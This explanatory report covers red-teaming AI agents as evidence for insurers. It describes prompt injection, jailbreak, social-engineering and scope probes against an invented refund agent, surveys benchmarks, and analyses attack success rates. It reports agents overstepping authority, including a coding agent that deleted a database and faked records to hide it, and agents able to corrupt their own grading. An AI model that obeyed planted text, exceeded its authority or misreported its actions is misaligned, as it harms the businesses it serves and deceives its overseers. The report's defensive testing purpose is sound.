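# Adversarial Testing of AI Agents as Evidence for Insurance

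## What is adversarial testing, and why would an insurer want it?

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a system fail under controlled conditions, so that its owner can find weaknesses before a criminal exploits them or they cause an accident. Companies have long paid outsiders to attack their networks in this way, a practice called penetration testing. AI agents are a newer target. An agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools. An agent's mistake can therefore be an action, such as making a payment, whereas a chatbot's mistake is limited to the text it produces.

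Businesses that use agents want insurance against this, but insurers have very few past losses to base prices on, so some have turned to tests. According to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, insurers often base AI policies on simulations that estimate how likely a system is to err. How far insurers can rely on this evidence depends on what can go wrong with an agent and how much the resulting losses cost.

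### A refund agent and how it loses money

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent chats with customers, reads their emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Its instructions allow refunds of up to $200, only on orders less than thirty days old and only to the card used for the purchase. A member of staff handles larger refunds.

The shop is invented, but the agent's design is ordinary and already risky. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers might cover agents, describes a precaution called the "rule of two". An agent should have at most two of three powers: processing input from untrusted sources, seeing non-public data, and communicating with the outside or making material changes inside. The refund agent has all three, since anybody can send it an email, it can see what customers bought,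 and it pays out money.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent follows them. The injection is direct if the attacker types the instructions to the agent, and indirect if they arrive in a web page, an email, a file or the result of a tool. At the shop, an attachment that looks like a scanned receipt might contain instructions that make the agent refund an order that never qualified. One $200 refund is too small a loss to insure, but the attacker can send the same attachment five hundred times under different names, and if no one notices, the shop loses $100,000. An injection could also make the agent send out other customers' order histories, and the shop would then have to pay for lawyers, notices to the people affected and perhaps dealings with a regulator.

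A jailbreak is input that a user writes to get a model to do what its rules forbid. It overlaps with direct injection, but the jailbreaker often wants the model to say something rather than take an action. For example, a user might get a shop's chatbot to libel a competitor or promise free returns for life. Whether the shop would have to keep a promise obtained by trickery is a legal question. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot made up without being tricked, and Trout and colleagues class that case as a reliability failure.

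Social engineering works on an agent much as it does on a human employee, through a false identity, pressure or a false story. For example, an attacker might pose as the finance director and ask for an urgent exception. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes how the engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about $25 million) in 2024 after criminals posed as senior executives on deepfake video calls and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer the money. Rosanes expects insurers and policyholders to dispute, in a claim of that kind, whether the transfer was voluntary or fraudulent. That question is unlikely to be easier to settle when an AI agent made the transfer.

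A scope violation is an action outside the authority given to the agent, whether or not anyone attacked it. The refund agent might pay $900 because the customer was clearly in the right. Or it might find that one complaint concerns a faulty batch and, trying to help, refund everyone who bought from that batch. Trout and colleagues give a real case from software development, in which a coding agent from the company Replit was told to freeze all changes but deleted a production database, then faked about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion.

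Testers look for these failures by red teaming, a structured attempt to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Trout and colleagues distinguish this from performance evaluation, a non-adversarial test of how often a system fails in the conditions expected in use. A performance evaluation of the refund agent would give it a thousand ordinary complaints and count the wrong refunds, while a red team would submit a forged receipt to try to cause one. The scope violation doesn't fit neatly into either category because it needs no attacker, but a tester can still set up situations likely to push the agent past its limit and see whether it stops.

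### What an underwriter has to find out

Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a risk, on what terms and at what price. It depends on how often losses occur (frequency) and how large each one is (severity). Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, which is the starting point for pricing, but insurers also consider them separately. Five hundred bad refunds of $200 cost the same as one $100,000 data leak, but a shop can predict the refunds and absorb them in its margins, while a leak is rare and the whole loss comes at once. Insurers must hold more capital against losses that vary more, even when the expected cost is the same.

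The underwriter also has to consider who applies. Suppose two shops use the same agent on the same underlying model, but one enforces the $200 ceiling in its payment software, where no email can change it, while the other only writes it in the agent's instructions. An insurer that cannot tell them apart will charge both an average price. The careful shop finds this too expensive and stays away, the careless one buys because the price is low for its risk, and the insurer ends up with riskier customers than it priced for. This is called adverse selection. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces all the other obstacles to insuring AI to the underlying problem that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed controls exist.

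The best argument for testing is that it can reveal differences a questionnaire misses. Both shops can truthfully write that their agent has a refund limit, but a tester who tries to get past it will learn whose limit holds. Such differences occur in practice. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from models of similar capability made by different companies. The results varied dramatically, apparently because the companies' safeguards differed.

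The security checks insurers already make before selling cyber policies may reveal little about the risks of AI agents. Erin Kenneally, who runs DLTASKOP, a company that aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 to judge whether a standard cyber control would have helped in each. She found none that applied in 329 of them and partial help in the other 28, as Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. She coded the incidents herself, and the conclusion suits her business. The proportion also depends heavily on what the incident databases collect, since her examples include an invented legal citation, which no one would expect a firewall to stop. Her reasoning is still sound. Multi-factor login establishes who is there and patching closes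 known holes, but neither shows an underwriter whether a properly logged-in agent will keep its decisions within its authority.

### Why the loss record is thin, and why it ages

Motor insurers have decades of accident data. Insurers have far less data on AI agents, partly because few agents have been at work for long and partly because of how insurers record claims. A policy drafted before agents existed may pay for the losses they cause because it neither mentions nor excludes them, which is known as silent cover. If the shop's cyber policy pays for the leaked order histories, the insurer records a cyber claim, and quite possibly nobody records that an agent caused the leak. Companies also have little reason to publicise failures that stay in-house, and insurers tend to regard what claims data they have as a competitive advantage and do not pool it.

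So there are signs that AI has caused losses, but they don't show how large the losses were. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said that their policyholders had already had losses linked to AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that AI-related lawsuits rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, but about a third of the cases concern patents, copyright, or privacy and similar personal harms, which would not help an insurer price cover for a refund agent.

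The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which employs the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to build a measure closer to an accident rate, like road deaths per mile driven. Its analysts combined press-reported incidents, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's moderation and account-ban figures into one index, and compared it with an index of usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The result is encouraging, but the report acknowledges that it is fragile. The series has only three annual points, some with missing data, and it mixes harms that happened with misuse that a company blocked. The incident index contains no monetary figures. It is also weighted towards consumer chatbots, whereas an insurer needs to know about agents used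 in businesses.

Even a good record would become outdated. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of task a coding agent can finish without human help has been doubling about every four months. An annual policy spans three doublings, so by renewal the newest agents could be handling tasks eight times as long as when the policy began. Task length doesn't measure loss, but its growth is a warning that the insured agent may change during the policy, especially since the shop can swap the agent's model or give it a new tool at any time. Trout and colleagues also think that the largest losses are getting larger as the rate of incidents falls, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. If they are right, an average over past years will overestimate the frequency of losses and underestimate their severity.

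### Silent cover, exclusions and policies that name AI

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover, meaning policies that were not priced for that risk. AIUC did not measure this figure, though it is widely cited as AIUC's finding. The report takes it from a fact sheet by the broker Aon, so it is best read as a broker's estimate. The Wall Street Journal also credits Aon, but for AI risks in general rather than agents in particular.

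AIUC has an interest here because it both insures AI agents and certifies them against its own standard. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that some industry figures call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to push new AI insurance products. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani replied that fear of legal liability has held back larger companies' use of AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), written by lawyers who advise policyholders, makes a milder objection, arguing that many AI losses still fall within traditional policies. It gives the examples of a biased hiring tool under employment practices cover and a failed logistics platform under cyber or property cover.

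The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Silent cover is a problem for the insurer, which may have to pay claims it never charged a premium for, but it may still be good insurance for the shop, at least until a claim leads to a dispute over the wording or the insurer withdraws the cover. The sceptics are right that "90% silent" does not mean "90% uninsured". But that doesn't help an underwriter set a price, and the CSIS paper, whose publisher sells no insurance, agrees with AIUC that the figures on frequency and severity are missing.

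Insurers can remove the cover with an exclusion, a clause that takes a named kind of loss out of a policy. The most important forms in the United States come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard wording for much of the industry. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes three optional exclusions that ISO introduced in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (libel, for instance) arising from generative AI from a general liability policy. CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to products cover and excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. The definition of generative AI includes any trained system with "the ability to create content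 or responses", so it would apply to the refund agent as well as to image generators.

However, these forms would rarely hurt the shop. General liability policies mainly cover bodily injury and property damage, as National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains, and money refunded to a thief is neither. The shop would claim under its crime, cyber or errors-and-omissions policies instead. A bigger threat to the shop is an exclusion like the "absolute" one that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for errors-and-omissions and directors' policies, which applies to almost any use of AI.

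It is unclear how many policies now contain such clauses. Hinton reports 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026, and CSIS, citing The Information, says state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. But as Kenneally told Hinton, an insurer can file an exclusion and never apply it. The insurer AIG told the Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. A Verisk executive who helped write the exclusions told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were using them.

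The trend toward excluding AI is clearer than its extent. In October 2026 Verisk said it was considering further optional exclusions, including one for agentic AI, and the broker Marsh wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a December analysis by the London law firm Stewarts, reports that cyber policies have so far mostly avoided such exclusions. It describes cover as less certain for a business whose own agent harms others, because errors-and-omissions cover generally requires someone to allege a wrongful act by the business, and an agent that acted by itself may leave no obvious human mistake to point to.

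Affirmative cover, which explicitly names AI losses, would settle such doubts, and a small market for it exists. Trout and colleagues report standalone policies with limits of up to $50 million, and CSIS gives a range of $25 million to $50 million. Those limits are more than enough for an online shop but very low for a company such as OpenAI. The insurer Cowbell plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized American firms from January 2027 that could suit a business using the refund agent. It covers AI systems that exceed their authority or act without a required approval, and may pay for misdirected transactions, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million in October to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance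 Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

An insurer that sells cover of this kind has to judge the agent with little or no claims history. Adversarial testing shows what someone can make the agent do, but the insurer also needs to know what losses will follow. Suppose it hires a red team, and the team gets the refund agent to pay out on a forged receipt at the fortieth attempt. The underwriter now knows that the refund limit can fail, and roughly how hard a skilled person had to work to break it. She does not know how many thieves will try in a year, whether they will give up after ten attempts, how long the payments would go on before someone in accounts noticed, or how much the shop could get back from the card company. Two shops with identical test results could differ on every one of these.

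## How is an AI agent tested against attack?

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to red-team agents themselves or to require applicants to do it. Many such tests follow a design from ETH Zurich. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces: an office suite, a Slack messaging space, a travel agency and an online bank. The agent does an ordinary job for a user, such as paying a bill, and meets an indirect injection along the way, such as an instruction to send money to the attacker. The researchers combined 97 jobs with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. After each run, a program compares the mailbox or bank account with its earlier state to check whether the agent did the user's job and whether it did the attacker's. The models tested are long out of date, but anyone testing the refund agent would follow much the same steps.

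### The system and the attacker

The tester first decides which parts of the system to test. For the refund agent, these should be the model, its instructions, its tools for email, orders and refunds, the payment software behind them, and the staff who handle larger refunds. Testing only the model is cheaper, but the shop never uses the model alone, and the other parts can make a large difference to what the agent does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs and recorded actions that nobody had authorised. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, one agent product took such actions in 1.1% of runs and another in 27.7%. The product with the lower rate stops to ask before it continues.

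The boundary must also include every place where an outsider's text can reach the agent. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by planting identical text either in the data a tool returned or in the tool's description, which tells the model what the tool is for. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the model that looked safer with the text in one position looked less safe with it in the other. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through returned data and 74.6% through descriptions, while GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable through returned data. Most models had no such gap, and for the median model, testing returned data alone understated the higher of the two success rates by only 1.4 percentage points. Tool descriptions are a concern for the shop if it uses tools from other companies, and much less of one if it writes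 its own.

The next step is to define the threat model, which states what the attacker knows and controls. Anyone can email the refund agent, chat with it, or buy something to get a genuine order number. Outsiders can't rewrite the agent's instructions, but if the shop lets other sellers write their own product listings, those sellers can put text in its database. *Securing AI agents* (2026), a white paper from the actuarial consultancy Milliman, describes a similar attack on a holiday-booking agent that Milliman built. A fictional hotel owner added a fake official notice to his own record, saying that the authorities had suspended his rivals' licences. The agent repeated this as fact to a later customer who had asked an ordinary question. A tester who only typed into the chat window would not have found this weakness.

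The security company DeepKeep attacked Milliman's agent through its public interface and never saw the code. That approximates an attack by a stranger, but a former employee would know more. In AgentDojo, using the correct names of the user and the model raised the attacker's success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, though using a wrong name roughly halved it. A former employee of the shop might also know which refund rules the payment software enforces and which exist only in the agent's instructions, and that would help an attacker far more than names.

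### Choosing the forbidden outcomes

The tester then lists what must not happen, in terms specific enough to check, such as "money leaves the shop for an order more than thirty days old" rather than "the agent behaves badly". The test provides evidence only about the losses on this list. If the list omits leaks of order histories, a thousand failed attacks on the refund tool are no evidence that the agent won't leak them.

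The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found AgentDojo's original list of attack goals too short for this reason. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes goals its staff added, such as running a program from an untrusted address, copying out all of a user's files, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI recommends looking at the results for each goal separately, because an agent that sends a stranger a harmless email and one that deletes files and demands a ransom both count as failures, but the second does far more harm. An underwriter concerned with severity has the same reason to look at each goal separately.

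The tester must also decide how far an attack has to get to count as a success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) counts a strict success only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details, and a relaxed success if the agent tries the harmful action. WASP, a 2025 benchmark for agents that browse the web, also separates partial progress from a completed attack, according to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026). If the refund agent obeys a planted instruction but enters the wrong order number, the shop loses nothing from that attack. The insurer would still want to know about the failure, because the next attacker may supply the right number.

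### Building the sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated copy of the agent's working environment. The shop's sandbox would have invented customers, a mailbox, an order database and a payment tool that moves pretend money. It has to keep track of changes, because the agent decides its next step from what it finds. For example, once the agent has refunded an order, the database has to show that order as refunded.

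Simple sandboxes can make a defence look better than it is. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 jobs require the agent to revise its plan based on what it reads. A defence can therefore do well by making the agent commit to a plan at the start and ignore everything afterwards. AgentDyn's own 60 jobs all require replanning, and they average about seven steps, compared with three and a half in AgentDojo. The refund agent also has to replan, because it can't decide whether to pay until it has read the complaint and looked up the order.

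*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) notes that if a test wipes the agent's context between jobs, it cannot detect an attack that is planted in one session and takes effect in a later one. If the refund agent keeps notes on its customers, the sandbox has to preserve those notes between jobs too.

### Four kinds of probe

For a prompt injection probe, the tester chooses a legitimate job, a goal for the attacker, and a place to plant text that the agent will read while doing the job. Li and colleagues insist that a real attacker must be able to reach that place. The agent fails if the attacker's goal comes about, even if it also does the legitimate job well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a further useful check in AgentDojo, in which testers give the agent the attacker's goal openly, as if it were the user's own request. If the agent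 can't achieve the goal even then, for example because it can't work the refund tool, its failure to act on the planted text is not evidence that it resists attack.

In a jailbreak probe, the tester plays the user, often over several turns. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper on a public competition, includes a conversation in which a user got an assistant to look up and disclose another patient's medical records. Palo Alto Networks' *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* (2026), a blog post promoting the company's testing product, describes a financial agent that withdrew $900 after the tester claimed the withdrawal was an internal trial. The agent fails if it says or does something its rules forbid, so the shop's list has to cover both promises and payments.

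A social engineering probe might present a forged approval, a category in *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), and the agent fails if it treats the approval as real. In Milliman's test, the attacker combined a fake system instruction with a plea of personal hardship, and the booking agent confirmed a free night. Because the attacker used both at once, the result doesn't show which of them worked. A better design repeats the request with and without the hardship plea. The tester should also include cases where the finance director has approved an exception and the approval is on file. The agent should act on the real approval and reject the forged one. If it rejects both, it has not shown that it can tell them apart.

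In the simpler of the two forms of scope probe, someone asks the agent for an action outside its authority. For example, an honest customer with a broken kettle asks for a refund on day 34, and the agent fails if it pays instead of declining or passing the case to staff.

In the other form, the agent gets a job that is easiest to finish by exceeding its authority. Suppose a customer is owed $380 for a faulty coffee machine. The refund agent could hand the case to staff and wait, or it could issue two refunds of $190, each under its refund limit. Nobody has suggested splitting the refund, and the customer would be happy with it. The agent fails if it does so, even though the customer is owed the money.

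These tests differ in whether the agent can finish the job without breaking a rule. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave security-testing agents 30 tasks that can't be completed without breaking a stated rule. In one, the agent has to find a code in a helpdesk ticket that its account can't open. It can get the code by reassigning the ticket to itself, which its instructions forbid, so any agent that reports the code has broken the rule. Because the agent must choose between failing and cheating, Caldwell and colleagues treat their violation rates as an upper bound for work where a permitted route exists. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that the agent can complete with or without overstepping. This is closer to the shop's position, where a permitted route usually exists. Zhang, Li and colleagues expanded 44 documented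 cases of agents overstepping into 286 tasks, each with an instruction, a definition of completion and a list of actions that the user did not authorise. Their sandbox also lets the agent carry on after it has finished the job, since some agents overstep at that point.

The wording of a scope probe can decide its result. Qu and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without that statement and never with it. So the tester should use the shop's own instructions word for word, without adding a reminder of what the agent is allowed to do. The temptation to overstep can also come from the data an agent reads. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses records containing remarks that make an unauthorised next step seem natural. Unlike injections, these remarks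 give no instruction. To test the refund agent this way, the tester could add a note to the order saying that fourteen other customers bought from the same faulty batch.

### Where the attacks come from

The cheapest source of attacks is a fixed library that someone has already written. A tester can run the same library on two shops' agents, or on one agent before and after a change, and compare the results. Since AgentDojo, researchers have published several libraries with wider coverage. *INFUSE* (2026) hides instructions in file names, configuration files, archives and terminal output, and *LivePI* (2026) aims for more realistic settings. *LivePI* also mentions ART, a private benchmark that AI developers use when they report on new models. A library's weakness is that it contains only known attacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that most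 benchmarks rely on ready-made templates that don't depend on what the agent has just read.

In automated search, a program writes attacks and uses the results to try again. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version, picking the most effective of four wordings for each test case, and the attack success rate rose about ten percentage points above that of the best single wording. Palo Alto Networks says its product first identifies what an agent does and which tools it has, then writes attacks to suit. Automated search mainly takes computing time, so a tester can run thousands of attempts, though the program may keep producing variations on a few ideas. A second search will not produce exactly the same attacks, so the tester has to save them to repeat the test.

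Human experts cost more than the other methods but find things those methods miss. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks well. Their red team developed adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular system under test, using some of AgentDojo's office jobs. They then tried the attacks on jobs they had held back, to check that they worked beyond those examples. The best existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments. But the result depends on who did the work. Another team might have stopped at 30% or found something worse, so an underwriter comparing two applicants can't easily tell whether a low success rate reflects a strong agent or a weak red team.

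Public competitions replace a few experts with a crowd, which tries a wider variety of attacks than any testing firm could provide. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models. But nobody can repeat a competition exactly, and prizes influence where people put their effort. The organisers tried to limit the influence of prizes by hiding the models' names, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the results. They also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, to be fair to those without it, so a business that leaves reasoning on is running a different system from the one tested. Gray Swan, the company that hosts the competition, has held further rounds in 2026. It also runs a bounty for attacks on agent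 software in commercial use, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

A business as small as the shop can afford to run an attack library after every change, and it can add automated search before a new version goes live. More than a few days of expert time would be hard to justify, and those days should be spent on the refund tool because it handles money.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

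An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. It may report an action it never took, or write a correct refusal after the money has gone. Palo Alto Networks supports its case of a $900 withdrawal with a transaction number and a new balance. In its other example, the agent agreed to get round a limit on transaction records and asked for the user's private token, but had not yet retrieved anything. Milliman's white paper reports that the agent confirmed the free night, but not that any booking changed. The withdrawal is the only loss among the three, though all are worth fixing.

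The tester compares the accounts, orders and mailboxes before and after each run. This shows a payment but can miss a leak, because reading a customer's file doesn't change it. The tester also needs a log of every tool call. Qu and colleagues had to record coding agents' activity in two ways, because some of the agents' built-in tools read and edit files without using the command line, which the researchers were already monitoring. Caldwell and colleagues count a forbidden tool call as a violation even if it returns an error.

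Programs can check states and calls consistently and with little effort, but only for outcomes that someone foresaw. For other outcomes, testers use people or another language model as a judge. In ScopeBench, the judge found 331 violations in runs where the agent had not handed in the secret code, which the automatic check alone would have missed. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that in injection tests, planted text that hijacks the agent might also hijack a judging model. Testers should also compare the judge's verdicts with people's. Zhang and colleagues had a person label 100 runs without seeing the model's verdicts, and the person and the model agreed on whether the agent had overstepped in 97 of them.

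The checker and its records must also be out of the agent's reach. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, warns that an agent can corrupt its own result if it can change the environment that grades it.

### Why harmless tasks have to be run too

An agent that refuses every refund passes every attack test but is useless to a shop. AgentDojo therefore reports how often the agent completes its jobs with and without an attack, as well as how often the attacker succeeds. An agent can also appear safe because it is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that attacks on weaker models often failed because those models couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions properly.

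The harmless tasks need to resemble real work, which includes legitimate instructions from third parties. Li and colleagues put such instructions into their tasks, such as a checkout page that asks the buyer to log in first. Some filters that did well on earlier benchmarks could not distinguish these instructions from attacks, and the agents using those filters completed almost none of their tasks. The refund agent gets such instructions constantly. A customer who writes "Please refund my card and don't give me store credit" is a third party instructing the agent, and the agent should usually comply.

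When Milliman placed DeepKeep's firewall in front of its booking agent, the firewall blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests. DeepKeep both found the agent's weaknesses and sells the firewall, so an insurer would want someone else to repeat the measurement. If these figures hold, a shop with a thousand legitimate requests a week would turn away forty. A manager who gets forty complaints may loosen the firewall or switch it off, and the insurer would then be covering an agent that nobody had tested.

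### One planted email, followed to the end

Suppose the tester emails the refund agent an attachment that looks like a receipt and contains one of four planted instructions. The first is to refund $150 to a card that did not pay for the order. The second is to refund $900 to the original card, and the third is to send the same $900 claim to staff as already verified. The fourth is to refund $180 to the original card for an order that is sixty days old. An attacker can profit from a refund to the original card by buying the goods himself and keeping them.

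The tester sends each version a hundred times. To keep the comparison simple, suppose the model obeys each version thirty times. The shop's payment software checks the card and the $200 limit, but the thirty-day rule exists only in the agent's instructions. All the figures are invented.

| Planted request | Times the model obeys | What happens next | Shop's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 to a different card | 30 | Permission check blocks all 30 | $0 |
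| $900 to the right card | 30 | Refund limit blocks all 30 | $0 |
| $900 claim sent to staff | 30 | Staff reject 27 and approve 3 | $2,700 |
| $180 on a sixty-day-old order | 30 | Nothing stops the payments | $5,400 |

A test of the model alone, without the payment software or staff, would find thirty failures out of a hundred in every row. The resulting 30% rate would not show which controls work or that the check on dates is missing. The same test would also give 30% for a careless shop that keeps all its rules in the agent's instructions. That shop would lose $4,500 on the first version and $27,000 on the second.

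Some defences that work elsewhere would not help the refund agent. Debenedetti and colleagues cut the attack success rate to 7.5% by having the agent choose the tools it needed before it read any untrusted data. However, in 17% of their cases, the tools needed for the user's job were also enough to carry out the attack. The same is true of the refund agent, which needs the refund tool to do its job.

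Benchmarks often leave out controls on purpose. Zhang and colleagues do not let access controls block the forbidden action, so that they can see whether the agent refrains on its own. That suits comparisons between models, but an insurer also needs the test run with the shop's controls on. The thirty runs in which the agent obeyed the attacker still matter to the insurer even when the loss is zero, because the shop could raise its refund limit next month.

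Human approval is the hardest control to test realistically. In their sandbox, Zhang and colleagues use a simulated user that refuses all of the agent's out-of-bounds proposals, but they acknowledge that real people may tire of confirming things. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned goals. The shop could similarly mix the planted $900 claims into the staff's normal queue without identifying them.

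## What does an attack success rate tell you?

Suppose a tester devises fifty scenarios for tricking the refund agent, such as a forged receipt or a false message from the finance director. She sends each scenario in twenty wordings, which makes 1,000 emails. Six emails get the agent to pay a refund that breaks the rules, and all six come from the same two scenarios.

An attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal, and testers can count it in several ways. Suppose a tester sends an agent 20 malicious emails in each of 50 scenarios, and 6 of the 1,000 emails work, all of them in the same 2 scenarios. The rate per attempt is 0.6%. The rate per scenario is 4%, because a scenario counts as broken if any of its emails worked. A tester can also report the share of scenarios broken within a fixed number of attempts. If the first success came on the third email in one scenario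 and on the sixteenth in the other, the rate is 2% within five attempts and 4% within twenty. A company selling the agent would probably quote 0.6%, while a company selling firewalls would probably quote 4%.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that in Gray Swan's public competition, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, the lowest rate of the 13 models. Yet participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because published rates usually count the goals an attacker achieved rather than the attacks that worked. A researcher can therefore raise the rate just by allowing more tries at each goal.

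The rate an insurer needs depends on the type of loss. If a single leak of the order histories causes all the damage, the insurer needs the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each success costs the shop another $200, the number of successes matters more, and the insurer can estimate it by multiplying the rate per attempt by the number of attempts. Five hundred emails with a 1% chance each would produce about five bad refunds, or $1,000.

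### From one attempt to many

If an attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Suppose the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that all k attempts fail is then (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once.

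Chouldechova and colleagues used this formula to criticise a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first method had 392 tries at each request, and the second had one. Even a 1% chance of success per try would give a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries. The researchers also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2, an older model from Meta. When they increased the randomness of the model's answers and tried each request fifty times, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader.

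"Success in k attempts" can also mean that all k attempts succeed, a stricter count described in *The Great Pretender* (2026). If an attack works half the time, its success rate over five independent attempts is 97% under the usual definition, which requires only one success, and 3% under the stricter one.

In agent-hijacking experiments published in January 2025, CAISI measured how repeating an attack changed its success rate. The experiments used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are too old to be a guide to any particular agent today. Across five attack goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. The lower figure suggests that some attacks kept failing however often the testers repeated them.

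Differences between scenarios explain much of this. As *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains, the formula can hold exactly for each item in a test while the average across items rises more slowly. The attacker breaks the weak scenarios early and spends further tries on the strong ones. In the extreme case, where the attack always works in one scenario out of a hundred and never works in the other 99, the success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a hundred.

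Real results fall between that case and the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. For the newer Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, where the formula gives 3.0%.

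Attackers also learn, which can push the rate above what the formula predicts. During the competition, successes against several models began to rise steeply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. The organisers think this may be when participants found a working strategy and started reusing it. So the formula may underestimate the danger from someone who studies each refusal before trying again, though it may overestimate the danger from someone who repeats one attack.

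A tester who can afford 100 attempts per scenario may still want to know what 1,000 would do. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict this for jailbreaks on 159 harmful requests. Applying the simple formula to each request's observed rate and averaging the results gave answers that were wrong by 12 percentage points on average. One reason is that a request with no successes in 100 tries counts as impossible. Their own method first estimates how the chances of success vary between requests, which gives a number α, and then predicts the rate at N attempts from the rate measured at n:

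rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

When α is lower, more requests are nearly immune and the rate climbs more slowly. For example, if the rate is 40% within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the predicted rate within 1,000 is 70%. Treating all attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed would give 99%. The method's average error was 1.7 percentage points.

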